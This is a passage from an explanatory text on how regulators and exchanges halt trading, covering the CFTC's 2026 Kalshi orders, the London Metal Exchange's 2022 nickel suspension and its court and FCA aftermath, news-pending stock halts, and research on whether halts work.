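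Intervening is even easier before anyone holds a contract. Two CFTC interventions in 2026 trapped no one in a position. In July the agency blocked the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's plan for round-the-clock trading in crude oil futures (Keely 2026, *CFTC Puts CME's 24/7 Crude Oil Contract Trading On Ice*). In October it stayed new sports contracts at two exchanges, using an ordinary power to examine exchanges' claims that their products are lawful (National Law Review, *Not So Fast*).

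### Two emergency orders to keep trading

In the summer of 2026, the CFTC used Section 8a(9) again, twice within a month, to stop others from closing a market. Kalshi is a New York exchange where people trade contracts on events such as elections and football games. Several states regard the sports contracts as unlicensed gambling, but the CFTC classes them as swaps, a type of derivative over which it claims exclusive authority.

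In June a Michigan court temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts in the state, and it later told the exchange to cancel and refund certain trades that Michigan residents had already made. On 12 July Kalshi filed an emergency rule under which it would sell off those positions at the market price and pay any loss. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) stayed the rule and directed Kalshi to honour the trades. The agency reasoned that if a state court could undo trades, people would worry that any trade might be undone, and prices would reflect that risk.

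Kalshi had told the CFTC that it could afford the refunds because few positions were involved. The CFTC replied that unwinding "even one executed trade" could distort the market, but a distortion that small falls far short of the major disturbance that the definition of an emergency requires. The CFTC's concern about how state courts might affect other derivatives in future was more serious, but it could have litigated that dispute without declaring an emergency. The order also cites the 1979 wheat decision to claim that no court may review the merits of the CFTC's emergency finding, although Congress provided for review in 1982.

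On 31 July New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked a state court to stop Kalshi from operating its event contracts in or from New York and sought more than $36 billion in damages, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Uses Emergency Authority to Keep Kalshi Trading* (2026). On 11 August, before any court had granted her request, the CFTC ordered Kalshi to keep operating normally. National Law Review's *CFTC Exercises Emergency Authority Amid New York Prediction Market Dispute* summarises the CFTC's reasons: a shutdown might force traders across the country to liquidate positions, and even the threat of one might distort prices or send traders to exchanges based in other states.

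These are real costs, and an official who can order a halt should perhaps also be able to prevent a harmful one. But Kalshi itself had notified the CFTC of the emergency, and the resulting order gave Kalshi an argument against the state, that federal and state law now required opposite things. On 10 November a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, wrote that the order "smacks of a collusive effort between a regulator and regulatee" (quoted in The Block's *Kalshi faces Monday hearing on New York order*, 2026). Ten days later another federal judge refused the CFTC's request to stop James from pursuing her case.

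It is also uncertain whether Section 8a(9) covers Kalshi's contracts. The section authorises action to protect trading in "any futures contract". Reed Smith noted in 2022 that Congress did not expressly extend the emergency power to swaps when it put them under the CFTC's authority, though another part of the act can be read as doing so.

The state court later granted a much narrower restraining order than James had proposed. It prevents Kalshi from offering sports betting to people under 21 in New York while her lawsuit continues, according to Engadget's *New York wins court order blocking Kalshi for users under 21*.

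## What went wrong when the London Metal Exchange halted nickel trading in 2022?

On 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended nickel trading after the price doubled in about five hours. It then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Two of the firms that lost profits sued over the cancellation, but did not object to the suspension. Three years later, the regulator fined the exchange for being badly prepared.

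The LME is the world's main centre for trading industrial metals. It is a commercial company, owned by the Hong Kong stock exchange's parent, but it has a legal duty to keep its market fair and orderly. Its most heavily traded contracts are for delivery in three months. A sister company, LME Clear, clears the trades and collects margin. Only members can trade directly on the exchange, so everyone else trades through them.

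### The squeeze on short positions

Nickel was already scarce in the LME's warehouses when Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Fears of sanctions pushed up the price, and the rise hurt several companies that had sold large amounts of nickel short. Suppose a company was short 1,000 tonnes at the close on Friday 4 March, when the price was $28,919 a tonne. By Monday's close the price was $48,078, and the company would have owed about $19 million more in margin. A company that can't raise the cash has to buy contracts to close its position. That pushes the price up further and leads to more margin calls, a spiral known as a short squeeze.

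The best-known short seller was Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial group that uses nickel. Home (2023) reports that an independent review found four big short sellers and one financial firm with a long position at the centre of the crisis. According to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), three of the ten largest short positions were entirely over the counter and five were partly so. One company had spread its position across twelve LME members. The LME therefore couldn't see how much nickel the short sellers might have to buy, although newspapers had been reporting on Tsingshan's position for days.

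### Monday's decision to wait

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British exchanges, later fined the exchange, and its *Final Notice* (2025) explaining the fine is the fullest account of what the exchange did next. Nickel rose from just under $30,000 when trading opened at 1 a.m. on Monday 7 March to $37,000 by 7:16 a.m. LME Clear called for more than $7 billion of margin that day, and three members missed the 9 a.m. deadline. By 2 p.m. LME Clear had stopped making intraday margin calls, partly because prices were moving so fast that some calls were out of date before they fell due.

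Several people suggested an automatic trigger. The Shanghai exchange's circuit breaker had halted nickel trading there after a 12 per cent rise, and the LME's Hong Kong staff asked London whether to do the same. The London office replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe". Some members asked for a price limit. At 4 p.m. the LME's Special Committee, made up of non-executives with power to intervene in the market, considered one and decided it needed more work.

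The committee had a respectable argument against limiting the three-month price. If war had really made nickel scarcer, a price limit would only hide the scarcity, and executives worried that an even bigger jump would follow any pause. Most of those at the meeting also expected the price to fall. The committee instead capped the prices of contracts due for delivery almost immediately, which did not restrain the three-month price.

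That evening the executives saw evidence against the war explanation. Russia also produces a great deal of aluminium, yet aluminium had fallen by 3 per cent while nickel had risen by 66 per cent. "There must be more to the story," one board member wrote. A manager replied that sanctions explained only the first 10 to 15 per cent of the rise and that short sellers closing their positions explained the rest. At 9:36 p.m. the LME told the FCA that it would see where things stood between 8 and 9 the next morning, several hours after trading was due to open at 1 a.m.

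### The night shift in Hong Kong

Overnight, a team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the LME's electronic market. They controlled its price bands, which automatically rejected orders too far from a reference price. The "dynamic" band limited the gap between one trade and the next. The "static" band was meant to slow larger moves, and no metal had ever hit it before that Monday. The team had then widened nickel's static band from $2,350 to $6,000, which still kept the price from moving more than $6,000 an hour.

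| London time, 8 March | Nickel price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | About $50,000 | Trading opens |
| 2:54 a.m. | $53,980 | Hong Kong staff email an alert to mailboxes that nobody monitors overnight |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | They switch off the price bands, and email managers in London 15 minutes later |
| About 5:30 a.m. | Below $70,000 | The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, wakes up and sees the price |
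| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks, a minute after a board member messages colleagues that the LME should suspend trading |
| 7:24 a.m. | About $80,000 | LME Clear circulates figures showing that members would owe $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. |
| 7:30 a.m. | About $80,000 | Executives meet and confirm the suspension |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | Trading stops |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The LME announces that it is cancelling the day's trades |

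The Hong Kong staff switched off the bands because traders complained that the system kept rejecting their orders. The staff had learned to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms, so they thought they should let a trade through if the trader really meant to pay $60,000. The trading operations team had been switching off bands in volatile markets since at least March 2021, without any written policy. On Monday evening, London colleagues had warned the Hong Kong staff that they might need to do it again.

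They had telephone numbers for managers in London but did not call, even though the only people who could stop trading were asleep there. Nobody had told them that the committee had discussed a price limit, that members might default, or that executives were thinking of suspending the market. A manager later told the FCA that the exchange had kept its guidance on calling loose because it wanted experienced staff to use their judgement. That can work if staff know what to look for, but these staff had never been taught that a fast-rising price could itself be a sign of disorder.

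The executives were also slow to halt trading. Chamberlain had concluded by about 5:50 a.m. that the market was disorderly, but trading continued for almost two and a half hours. They were aiming to halt it before the 9 a.m. margin deadline, and one suggested doing so only if the price was still up by at least 20 per cent at 7:30. An immediate halt, even a provisional one, would have left them with fewer trades to cancel.

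### Cancelling trades that had already happened

A halt stops new trades but does not undo existing ones. Suppose that at 7 a.m. a fund sold 100 tonnes of nickel at $80,000 a tonne to a company that was closing a short position, and the price later fell back to $48,000. If the trade stands, the company has paid the fund $3.2 million more than the nickel is now worth. Cancelling the trade erases the fund's gain and the company's loss, but also restores the company's short position. If the fund had meanwhile bought nickel elsewhere to cover its sale, it would be stuck with that purchase.

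US stock exchanges cancel trades that still go through after a halt has begun, but the LME cancelled trades made as much as eight hours before its halt, while its market was officially open.

The courts put the value of the cancelled trades at about $12 billion, and the FCA at $13.4 billion. These figures are the total size of the trades, and the cancellation shifted much less money between the parties. Elliott, a hedge fund group, said it lost $456 million in profit. In 2021 it had bet on a rise by buying options to purchase nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. Jane Street, a trading firm, said it lost $15 million. The cancellation benefited those who had bought at the night's prices and the members who could not have paid their margin. It also spared LME Clear from handling several defaults at once.

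The exchange defended itself mainly by pointing to those defaults. At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives discussed the options on a 52-minute call. If the trades stood and LME Clear used their prices to set margin, margin calls would total $19.75 billion. The exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four more were at risk. LME Clear would then have had to take over the defaulters' positions, and the defaults could have disrupted the markets for other metals, which the same members also traded.

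The claimants replied that the LME could have let the trades stand and set margin using Monday's closing price. The extra margin would then have been only $750 million, according to a spreadsheet. Adrian Farnham, the chief executive of LME Clear, had rejected this option because the clearing house might then hold too little money to cover its risks, and he thought some members might still default. Others on the call said it would be inconsistent to enforce trades at the night's prices while treating those prices as meaningless for margin.

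Farnham's caution was understandable, because a mistake could have brought down members that had nothing to do with nickel. But the claimants' option deserved more attention than it got. The figure that best supported it arrived at 9:47, about five minutes before the call ended. The executives also rejected adjusting the prices of the trades, because the parties might never have agreed to trade at the new prices.

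The exchange also had to decide how far back to cancel trades. Nobody on the call thought they could identify when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close as the last point at which it had been in a good state. The LME therefore cancelled trades at around $50,000 as well as those at $100,000. It let Monday's trades stand, although nickel's rise that day was nearly five times as large as any other daily move in twenty years.

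Chamberlain didn't know that his staff had switched off the price bands at 4:49 a.m. Senior managers found out only around 9 March. Had they known on the 8th, they might have cancelled trades only from 4:49 onward, because the earlier ones had taken place under some control.

### What the courts decided

Elliott and Jane Street asked the High Court to declare the cancellation unlawful. The judges considered whether the LME had the power to cancel the trades, whether it had acted fairly, and whether a reasonable exchange could have made the same decision. In November 2023 they ruled for the LME on all three questions, but they did not have to decide whether cancelling was the best choice.

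LME rules allow the exchange to cancel a trade where it "considers it appropriate", which the judges read as only in exceptional circumstances. Much of the case was about the meaning of "orderly", which neither the law nor the LME's rules define. Chamberlain had asked whether the price had become disconnected from the value of physical nickel without any news to explain it. The claimants' expert, a former head of market operations at the LME, thought a market was orderly if traders could reach it, the system matched their orders and published the prices, and nobody was cheating. On that test, the market could have been orderly at any nickel price. The judges preferred Chamberlain's approach, which was consistent with IOSCO's guidance, and said that courts should be cautious about second-guessing specialists who have to act quickly.

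The claimants also complained that the LME had heard from members who feared margin calls but had not consulted the traders who would lose from a cancellation. One member had emailed at 6:30 a.m. to say that the exchange now had to cancel trades. The High Court answered that the situation was urgent because other metals were still trading, and members close to default could have kept trading with people who didn't know the danger. It added that the executives already knew who would lose. That is probably true, but people are more likely to accept a decision that hurts them if they have been heard, and the exchange earns its money from the members who were asking for help.

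No one took formal notes of the two meetings either, although an exchange can have someone record its reasons even when it is cancelling $12 billion of trades in a hurry. The judges had to rely mainly on statements that the executives wrote later, and thought that in places the witnesses were reconstructing what they must have been thinking.

Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. Tobin and Onstad report in *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* that Lord Justice Males called the price spike "a once in a generation event". According to City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*, the court held that the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades in such a case.

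The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that under British law, much as in the United States, an exchange is immune from damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith. British law also allows damages if the exchange breached human rights law. Elliott did not allege bad faith, so to win damages it had to show that the LME had unlawfully interfered with its property. The High Court had rejected this claim. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the appeal judges accepted Elliott's argument that the trades were property, because they had "clear economic value", but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel the trades.

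The judges fairly noted that sophisticated traders had agreed to rules containing this power. But the LME had never told the market that the static bands existed or that its staff sometimes switched them off, so those traders had not agreed to everything that happened that night.

### What the FCA punished

The LME had commissioned its own review from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which reported in January 2023. According to NERA, an Oliver Wyman subsidiary that worked on the review, it was meant to examine the events leading up to the suspension and suggest how to prevent a repeat. The report concluded that there had been a short squeeze, but Katten's *The Unprecedented Events of March* notes that the report gave no opinion on whether suspending trading was right. In its response, the LME (2023) highlighted the report's correct finding that the over-the-counter market had played a significant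 role, which was the part of the episode for which the exchange was least to blame.

In March 2025 the FCA concluded that the LME's systems and controls had not been good enough to keep trading orderly under severe stress. It found that the exchange had trained its night staff poorly, had no proper system for alerting senior managers, and had neither written nor published adequate rules on its price bands. It fined the LME £9.2 million, after a 30 per cent discount for settling, in its first enforcement action against a British exchange.

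The FCA's findings are consistent with the court rulings, because the FCA did not penalise the exchange for suspending trading or cancelling trades. The courts examined decisions that executives had made within a few hours, while the FCA examined four years of preparation. Executives can choose lawfully among bad options even if their own company's failings made those options so bad.

The FCA also criticised the LME's conduct afterwards. The FCA asked about the price bands on 6 April 2022, but the LME didn't disclose until 19 May that staff had switched them off. The FCA accepted that the delay was not deliberate. The LME had kept no reliable record of the settings and had to piece one together.

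The LME accepted the findings but pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Arithmetic partly supports the exchange. At $6,000 an hour, the price could have risen from $60,000 at 4:49 to only about $68,000 by 6:08, far below the actual peak. But it could still have reached about $80,000 by 8:15, roughly where it was when trading stopped. The bands would have given the executives more time, but that time would have been of little use unless someone in Hong Kong had called them, and the bands would not have provided cash to traders with short positions.

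### The changes since 2022

Nickel trading resumed at 8 a.m. on 16 March 2022 with a new limit of 15 per cent on daily price moves. The LME had considered a similar limit nine days earlier and put it off. A 15 per cent limit applied from the close on Friday 4 March would have held the price to about $33,300 on Monday and $38,200 on Tuesday. Members would have faced smaller margin calls and had a night to find the money for each one.

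The limit has drawbacks. A short seller trying to close a position may find that nobody will sell at the capped price, and trading may move over the counter, where the limit does not apply. A sustained squeeze could still double the price in five days.

The LME now requires weekly reports on large over-the-counter positions, and the FCA has adopted rules on the risks from such positions. A weekly report would not have tracked a squeeze that went from alarming to catastrophic between Friday and Tuesday, but it could have shown beforehand how large the short positions were. The exchange would get a faster warning if members had to report when a client misses a significant margin call, which Oliver Wyman also suggested as a possibility, according to the South China Morning Post's *HKEX-owned London Metal Exchange should tighten rules*.

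The exchange did not reopen nickel trading in Asian hours until March 2023, a year after the crisis. That month it also announced a plan to improve its real-time monitoring and the way it sets price limits. The FCA's notice does not specify what price move now obliges the night staff to wake a manager, the rule that would have mattered most on 8 March. The FCA described the reforms as "a materially enhanced set of mitigants", but it was judging their design and cited no later squeeze that had tested them.

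## How do exchange officials decide to halt a stock before news?

The LME stopped nickel trading hours after the price had surged, but American stock exchanges often try to stop trading before the price moves. In a news-pending halt, an exchange stops trading in one company's shares because the company is about to publish important news. Exchanges have done this since at least the mid-1970s, and a standing team of staff makes the decision.

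Suppose a drug company listed on the NYSE plans to announce at 11 a.m. that a new medicine has succeeded in a trial. Its shares last traded at $20. The company must notify the exchange at least ten minutes before publishing, so it calls by 10:50.

*Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2017) reports that the NYSE and Nasdaq each have a group called MarketWatch, which judges whether the news is material, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to significantly affect the market for the shares. Its staff question the company, follow the newswires and watch trading in the stock for signs that the news has leaked. They have no formula for this judgment. The NYSE's manual for listed companies leaves the decision to "the opinion of the Exchange" and describes the purpose of a halt as giving the public "a period of calm" to evaluate the announcement.

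Most announcements don't lead to a halt. From 2012 to 2015, the companies that Marshall and colleagues studied filed 168,187 reports of major events with the SEC. The researchers counted 7,914 halts in the same years, so even if each halt matched a different filing, fewer than one filing in twenty had a halt. Many of the filings were probably minor or came out when the market was closed.

If the staff decide to halt trading in our drug company's stock, they declare a regulatory halt with a code for the reason. In historical data on NYSE-listed stocks, P stands for pending news and D for news being released. The exchange notifies the other exchanges and the processor, the organisation that runs the shared data feed. The processor then sends a machine-readable message, and the other venues' computers stop matching orders in the stock. Many venues rely on this message alone, according to the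 NYSE filing that the SEC published in 2025. If the feed is down, the listing exchange has to announce the halt through its own data feeds, its website or status messages, and traders may take longer to act on these.

The company publishes its announcement at 11. Traders read it, cancel old orders and send in new ones. When the exchange concludes in good faith that trading can resume in an orderly way, it reopens the stock with an auction. On the NYSE, a designated market maker (a firm responsible for trading in that stock) normally runs the auction.

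### How the auction finds one price

The auction price is the one at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers have ordered 300 shares at up to $24, 200 at up to $23, 400 at up to $22 and 500 at up to $21. Sellers have offered 200 shares at $20 or more, 300 at $21 or more, 300 at $22 or more and 400 at $23 or more. Someone willing to pay $24 will also buy at $22, so the orders add up as follows:

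| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,400 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 to buy |
| $21 | 1,400 | 500 | 500 | 900 to buy |
| $22 | 900 | 800 | 800 | 100 to buy |
| $23 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 700 to sell |
| $24 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 900 to sell |

The stock reopens at $22, and 800 shares trade at that price. Everyone pays or receives $22, including the buyer who would have paid $24 and the seller who would have accepted $20.

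Without a halt, the first person to read the news could have profited at the sellers' expense. If the two lowest-priced sell orders had been placed before the announcement, that person could have bought 200 shares at $20 and 300 at $21 before the sellers canceled their orders. With the stock at $22, the buyer would be $700 ahead. In the auction, the sellers get that money instead.

An exchange can undermine a reopening auction by limiting the price it can reach. On 24 August 2015, after a steep overnight fall in Chinese shares, prices of American exchange-traded funds swung wildly. Many were listed on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE. For securities above $50, Arca let a reopening auction move the price no more than 1 per cent from the last trade. A fund that had last traded at $60 could therefore reopen no lower than $59.40. If the buyers were waiting at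 $55, most of the sell orders would not trade in the auction. They would stay in the queue, push the price down as soon as ordinary trading resumed, and set off another automatic pause.

The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018) reports 999 pauses on Arca that day, 697 of them in securities that had already paused. Arca's price limits were meant to stop a few stray orders from setting an absurd price, but they were too tight for that morning. Arca had also never put them in its rules, so traders had no way of knowing about them.

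### Halts that staff must call, and halts they may call

The NYSE's revised Rule 7.18 lists mandatory and discretionary halts separately. Some of the mandatory halts require almost no judgment from staff. For example, if the exchange learns that a fund's net asset value (the value of its holdings per share) is not going out to all traders at the same time, it must halt trading in the fund until everyone can get the figure.

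News-pending halts are on both lists because each list refers to the same part of the manual for listed companies. Under the manual, the staff decide whether the news calls for a halt, so a "mandatory" news halt is mandatory only once they have decided that it does.

The exchanges have widened their discretion to halt trading over technical failures. Nasdaq's old rule on "extraordinary market activity" mainly covered trades far from the market price. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), Nasdaq argued that prices can look orderly while a computer fault duplicates orders or loses data, leaving traders unsure which shares they own. Nasdaq proposed a definition that covers such cases, and the NYSE later copied it. Its list of examples is deliberately incomplete.

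In 2026, by contrast, the exchanges planned mandatory halts for corporate actions, such as mergers, stock splits and changes of ticker symbol. Under the rules, which still needed regulatory approval when the NYSE described them, a stock would not trade overnight before such a change takes effect. The NYSE's *Extended-Hours Trading* (2026) lists nine categories. Some are precise, such as a dividend worth at least 25 per cent of the closing price, or $10 on a $40 share. The ninth still relies on judgement, because it covers any other event for which the exchange thinks a halt is necessary or appropriate.

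The revised Rule 7.18 was not yet in operation when the NYSE filed it in June 2025, because all the exchanges have to switch over together. It was still not in operation when a sister exchange, NYSE American, updated its own lists in March 2026, according to PRIA's summary of that filing, *NYSE American Refreshes Trading Halt Lists for Clarity* (2026). Traders are to get at least 30 business days' notice of the change.

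### One exchange or all of them

Staff must also decide whether to call a regulatory halt, which binds every venue, or an operational one, which binds only their own exchange. News-pending halts are always regulatory. For a technical fault, the right choice depends on where the fault is. If a single exchange's computers fail, a regulatory halt would stop markets that are working normally, which the NYSE calls the "brittle market" risk.

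The NYSE's outage of 8 July 2015 was an operational halt, although the exchange's rules did not yet use that name. The reporter John McCrank attributed it to a flawed software rollout. At 10:45 a.m. the exchange's monitoring systems began to show customers losing their connections to the computers that matched orders. By 10:51 other venues had begun withholding orders from the exchange. By 11:07 senior operations staff believed the problem was persistent, and by 11:14 it had reached 22 of the 25 main trading units at the NYSE and NYSE American. Managers opened a conference call at 11:17, and the exchanges' president ordered a full suspension at 11:27. Trading stopped at 11:32 for about three and a half hours, though the same stocks could still trade on other exchanges.

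The order came ten minutes after the call began, which is fairly quick, certainly by the LME's standards. The SEC objected to what the two exchanges did in the 47 minutes before the halt, not to the halt itself. They kept labelling their quotations as "automated" although many customers could not reach them. Other venues generally have to respect automated quotations. If the NYSE showed shares for sale at $30, a rival was not supposed to sell them to a customer at $30.01, even if the $30 offer could not actually be filled. A rival could declare that the NYSE was malfunctioning and ignore its prices, and several did. An exchange that delays its own halt can therefore also interfere with trading on markets that are working.

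The SEC called this negligence, not fraud. The two exchanges' share of market data revenue for those 47 minutes was only about $9,000, so they had little reason to mislabel the prices on purpose. They had no standard for deciding when a quotation was no longer automated. They later adopted one that requires them to suspend trading if customers' connections become too poor.

### The halt that Arca did not mean to call

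A few months earlier, Arca had got the scope of a halt wrong. At about 10:05 a.m. on 31 March 2015, a program on one of its trading units got stuck in a loop and sent 212 million unwanted messages to the system that published its prices. Staff spent about 20 minutes trying to clear the backlog, then sensibly decided to suspend trading in the 134 affected securities only on Arca. They sent traders a message saying that Arca was unavailable for those securities.

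But the operations team looked up the wrong page of its instruction manual and ran the commands for a "halt procedure". These sent every venue a regulatory halt message, which stopped trading in all 134 securities across the country. At 10:46, about 20 minutes later, Arca lifted the regulatory halt and replaced it with the local suspension. Arca resumed its own trading at 12:19 p.m.

Other venues must obey the listing exchange, so a mistaken halt spreads across the market as fast as a justified one. A venue that thought Arca had made an error could not have refused to halt for that reason. The national plan at the time did not allow regulatory halts for technical problems. The new rules do, but only if the problem has a severe effect across the market, so a fault confined to Arca would probably still call for an operational halt.

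The trouble lasted until the close. Restarting the publishing system had damaged one of Arca's data feeds, so the exchange could not use it to tell traders how many buy and sell orders were waiting for the closing auctions. Arca ran the auctions anyway, and at least eight heavily traded funds closed at prices well away from the value of their assets. It was the last day of a quarter, when investment companies use closing prices to report their holdings.

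In March 2018 the NYSE, NYSE American and Arca settled all of these matters for $14 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The penalty arose from five investigations, according to the SEC's *NYSE to Pay $14 Million Penalty for Multiple Violations* (2018), so we can't tell how much of it was for the mistaken halt. It matched a 2015 penalty that the SEC had called its largest ever against an exchange (Fortune, 2018). The case also included the first charge under Regulation SCI, the rules on backup systems that followed Hurricane Sandy. For about a year after those rules took effect, the NYSE and NYSE American had no adequate backup of their own, so they planned to rely on Arca's in a disaster.

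Arca's remedy was simple. It rewrote the instructions so that staff could clearly tell the two kinds of halt apart.

### Which companies get a halt?

Marshall and colleagues examined how exchanges used their discretion in 7,914 halts at 2,391 companies on the NYSE and Nasdaq from 2012 to 2015, counting at most one halt per company per day. Prices moved by an average of 10.9 per cent over two trading days around a halt. The median was 4.6 per cent, so a minority of very large moves pulled the average up. The share of companies with at least one halt rose from 3.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2012 to 9.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2015.

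The sample mixes news halts with automatic pauses after sharp price moves, which helps to explain why the median halt lasted just under seven minutes while the average was about 100. The data do not include the reason for a halt in a Nasdaq stock, so the researchers counted a halt as "proactive" if the price had moved by less than 5 per cent in the previous five minutes. This worked fairly well where they could check it, since 92 per cent of the identifiable news halts that they could sort met this test.

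Bad news was more likely to lead to a halt than good news of the same size, although the exchanges' rules treat the two alike. The gap seemed wider for proactive halts, where staff have more choice, but the researchers called that evidence preliminary. The NYSE was less likely than Nasdaq to halt a stock. The researchers had expected this because the NYSE's market makers have stronger duties to trade against sudden swings.

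In the September 2018 version of the study, Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) also found that halts were less likely at companies whose chief executives traded opportunistically in the company's shares (roughly, whose trades looked well timed rather than routine) and at companies with low short interest (few shares sold short). This version reports five or more halts on 97 per cent of trading days, whereas the 2017 version reported 72 per cent for the same years. The researchers presumably changed which halts they counted, so neither figure should carry much weight. The average price move remained about 11 per cent.

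The researchers conclude that exchanges call halts to suit the companies that list with them. Exchanges do have a motive, since a listed company can move its listing, and its fees, to another exchange. A company whose stock is heavily shorted may especially want a halt when it has bad news.

The preference for halting on bad news also has an explanation that doesn't involve favouritism. Bad news can set off margin calls and forced selling, and good news has no equally strong equivalent. The result on chief executives is harder to justify, because an executive's trading habits have no bearing on whether an announcement is important. But favouritism may not be the cause there either, since exchange staff depend on companies to call them, and an executive who profits from trading on undisclosed news may be slow to do so.

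### Do these halts calm trading?

The best-known test suggests the opposite. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared NYSE halts with "pseudohalts", periods without a halt that matched the real ones in time of day, length and size of price move. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 per cent higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

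Shane Corwin and Marc Lipson were more favourable in *Order Flow and Liquidity Around NYSE Trading Halts* (2000). They found that traders sent and cancelled many more orders during a halt, and that the reopening price predicted later prices well, so the auction served its main purpose. But few shares were on offer near the best prices around the time of a halt, so large trades would have been difficult.

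The way a stock reopens may matter as much as the halt. Christie, Corwin and Harris studied news halts on Nasdaq in *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (2002). When a stock reopened the same day after only five minutes for dealers to post prices, bid-ask spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. When it reopened the next morning after 90 minutes of posted prices, spreads did not change significantly and volatility rose much less. This is a good argument for giving traders time to exchange information before a reopening, but a weaker one for halting in the first place, because neither group shows what would have happened if the stock had kept trading.

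All such comparisons are difficult because staff choose to halt the stocks whose news they expect to matter. Suppose two stocks each rise by 8 per cent in an hour, one because of a takeover offer and the other on a vague rumour. The exchange halts the first. Heavy trading follows, but the takeover offer would have caused heavy trading anyway. Matching the two stocks by the size of the price move does not remove that difference. Lee, Ready and Seguin also adjusted for the amount of press coverage, which explained only part of the gap. But press coverage doesn't include what a company tells the exchange privately before a halt.

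The most similar stocks can also be poor controls for a halted stock, because the halt, or the news behind it, affects them too. *The information content of trading halts* examined stocks that kept trading while an NYSE stock in the same industry was halted. Their spreads widened and their trading volume rose. A fair test would require an exchange to identify borderline announcements and halt trading for a random half of them, which no exchange seems likely to try.

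The final version of the discretion study avoids part of this problem by comparing halts with other halts. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2023) estimated how far the characteristics of the company and its news could explain each decision to halt, and treated the unexplained part as discretion. Halts that involved more discretion were less likely to reopen at an efficient price and more likely to have been unnecessary, meaning that the price barely moved while trading was stopped.

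The unexplained part partly reflects information that staff have and researchers don't. A small price move doesn't prove that a halt was a mistake, since staff had to decide before anyone else had seen the news. But if staff had used their private information well, their discretionary halts should have worked better than the predictable ones, and they worked worse. This is a fair reason to doubt that the extra discretion helps investors, though it does not show that exchanges should stop halting stocks before news.

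In a reply published in the same journal, *Discussion of "Why Can't I Trade?"*, Drake (2023) argued that there is very little evidence that trading halts of any kind, discretionary or not, achieve their aims. This worried him because halts have become steadily more frequent. The older studies offer a little support, at least for reopening auctions. But after three decades of research, the case for news-pending halts rests more on fairness, such as denying our fast trader the $700, than on proof that they calm the market.

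### Who answers the phone at night?

Halting a stock before news will become harder when overnight trading starts in December 2026. The market will then pause for only one hour each weekday evening, from 8 to 9 p.m.

For mergers, splits and other corporate actions, the exchanges will publish the list of halted stocks at 8:15 p.m. and again at 8:40, then send a last message at about 8:55, five minutes before trading starts. The stocks will stay halted until morning, when those listed on the NYSE will reopen by auction after 9:30 a.m., and those on its sister exchanges at 8 a.m. Staff can prepare most of this in advance because companies normally announce such changes ahead of time. Only the ninth category requires staff to make a judgement that evening.

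The notice rules that Marshall and colleagues described in 2017 suited a market with no trading in the middle of the night. A Nasdaq company that published news between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. had to warn the exchange ten minutes ahead, but one that published outside those hours only had to do so by 6:50 a.m. If that rule still applied, a company could release its trial results at 11 p.m., while its shares were trading, and comply by telling Nasdaq almost eight hours later. The exchanges will need a notice rule that covers the night, and companies will need staff available at night to follow it.

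The person on duty at night will also face a worse choice than a daytime colleague. A needless halt during the day may keep investors from trading for a few minutes, but a stock halted at night will stay closed until the next session. Waiting is risky too, because with so few traders active, a handful of fast ones could fill most of the orders placed before the news at outdated prices.

Exchange staff have missed large problems during the day, too. One morning in 2023, the NYSE failed to hold some of its opening auctions and did not understand the full extent of the failure until nearly 90 minutes after trading began, RTTNews reported. By then the error had contributed to automatic pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades. The NYSE had no written procedure for checking that the auctions had taken place, and it later paid a $9 million penalty. Unlike the LME, an American exchange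 that trades overnight should give its night staff the power to halt trading, or at least a firm rule about when to wake someone who has that power.

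## Do human decisions or automatic triggers stop markets better?

An automatic trigger can stop a market in a fraction of a second, while people need minutes at best. The NYSE's managers ordered their July 2015 halt after ten minutes on a conference call, and the London Metal Exchange stopped nickel trading more than five hours after its first overnight alert. But people can find out why a price is moving, while most triggers measure only how far it has moved. Which method works better depends mainly on how fast the damage grows and how much harm a needless halt does.

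### The argument for discretion

In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam restated the theoretical case for discretion he first made in a 1995 paper. He assumes that some investors can't watch the market all the time and need protection when it becomes illiquid, meaning that even modest orders move the price a lot. Someone who sells then gets a bad price, and closing the market would prevent that loss. The exchange therefore needs a sign that the market has become illiquid, and a price trigger uses a large price move as that sign.

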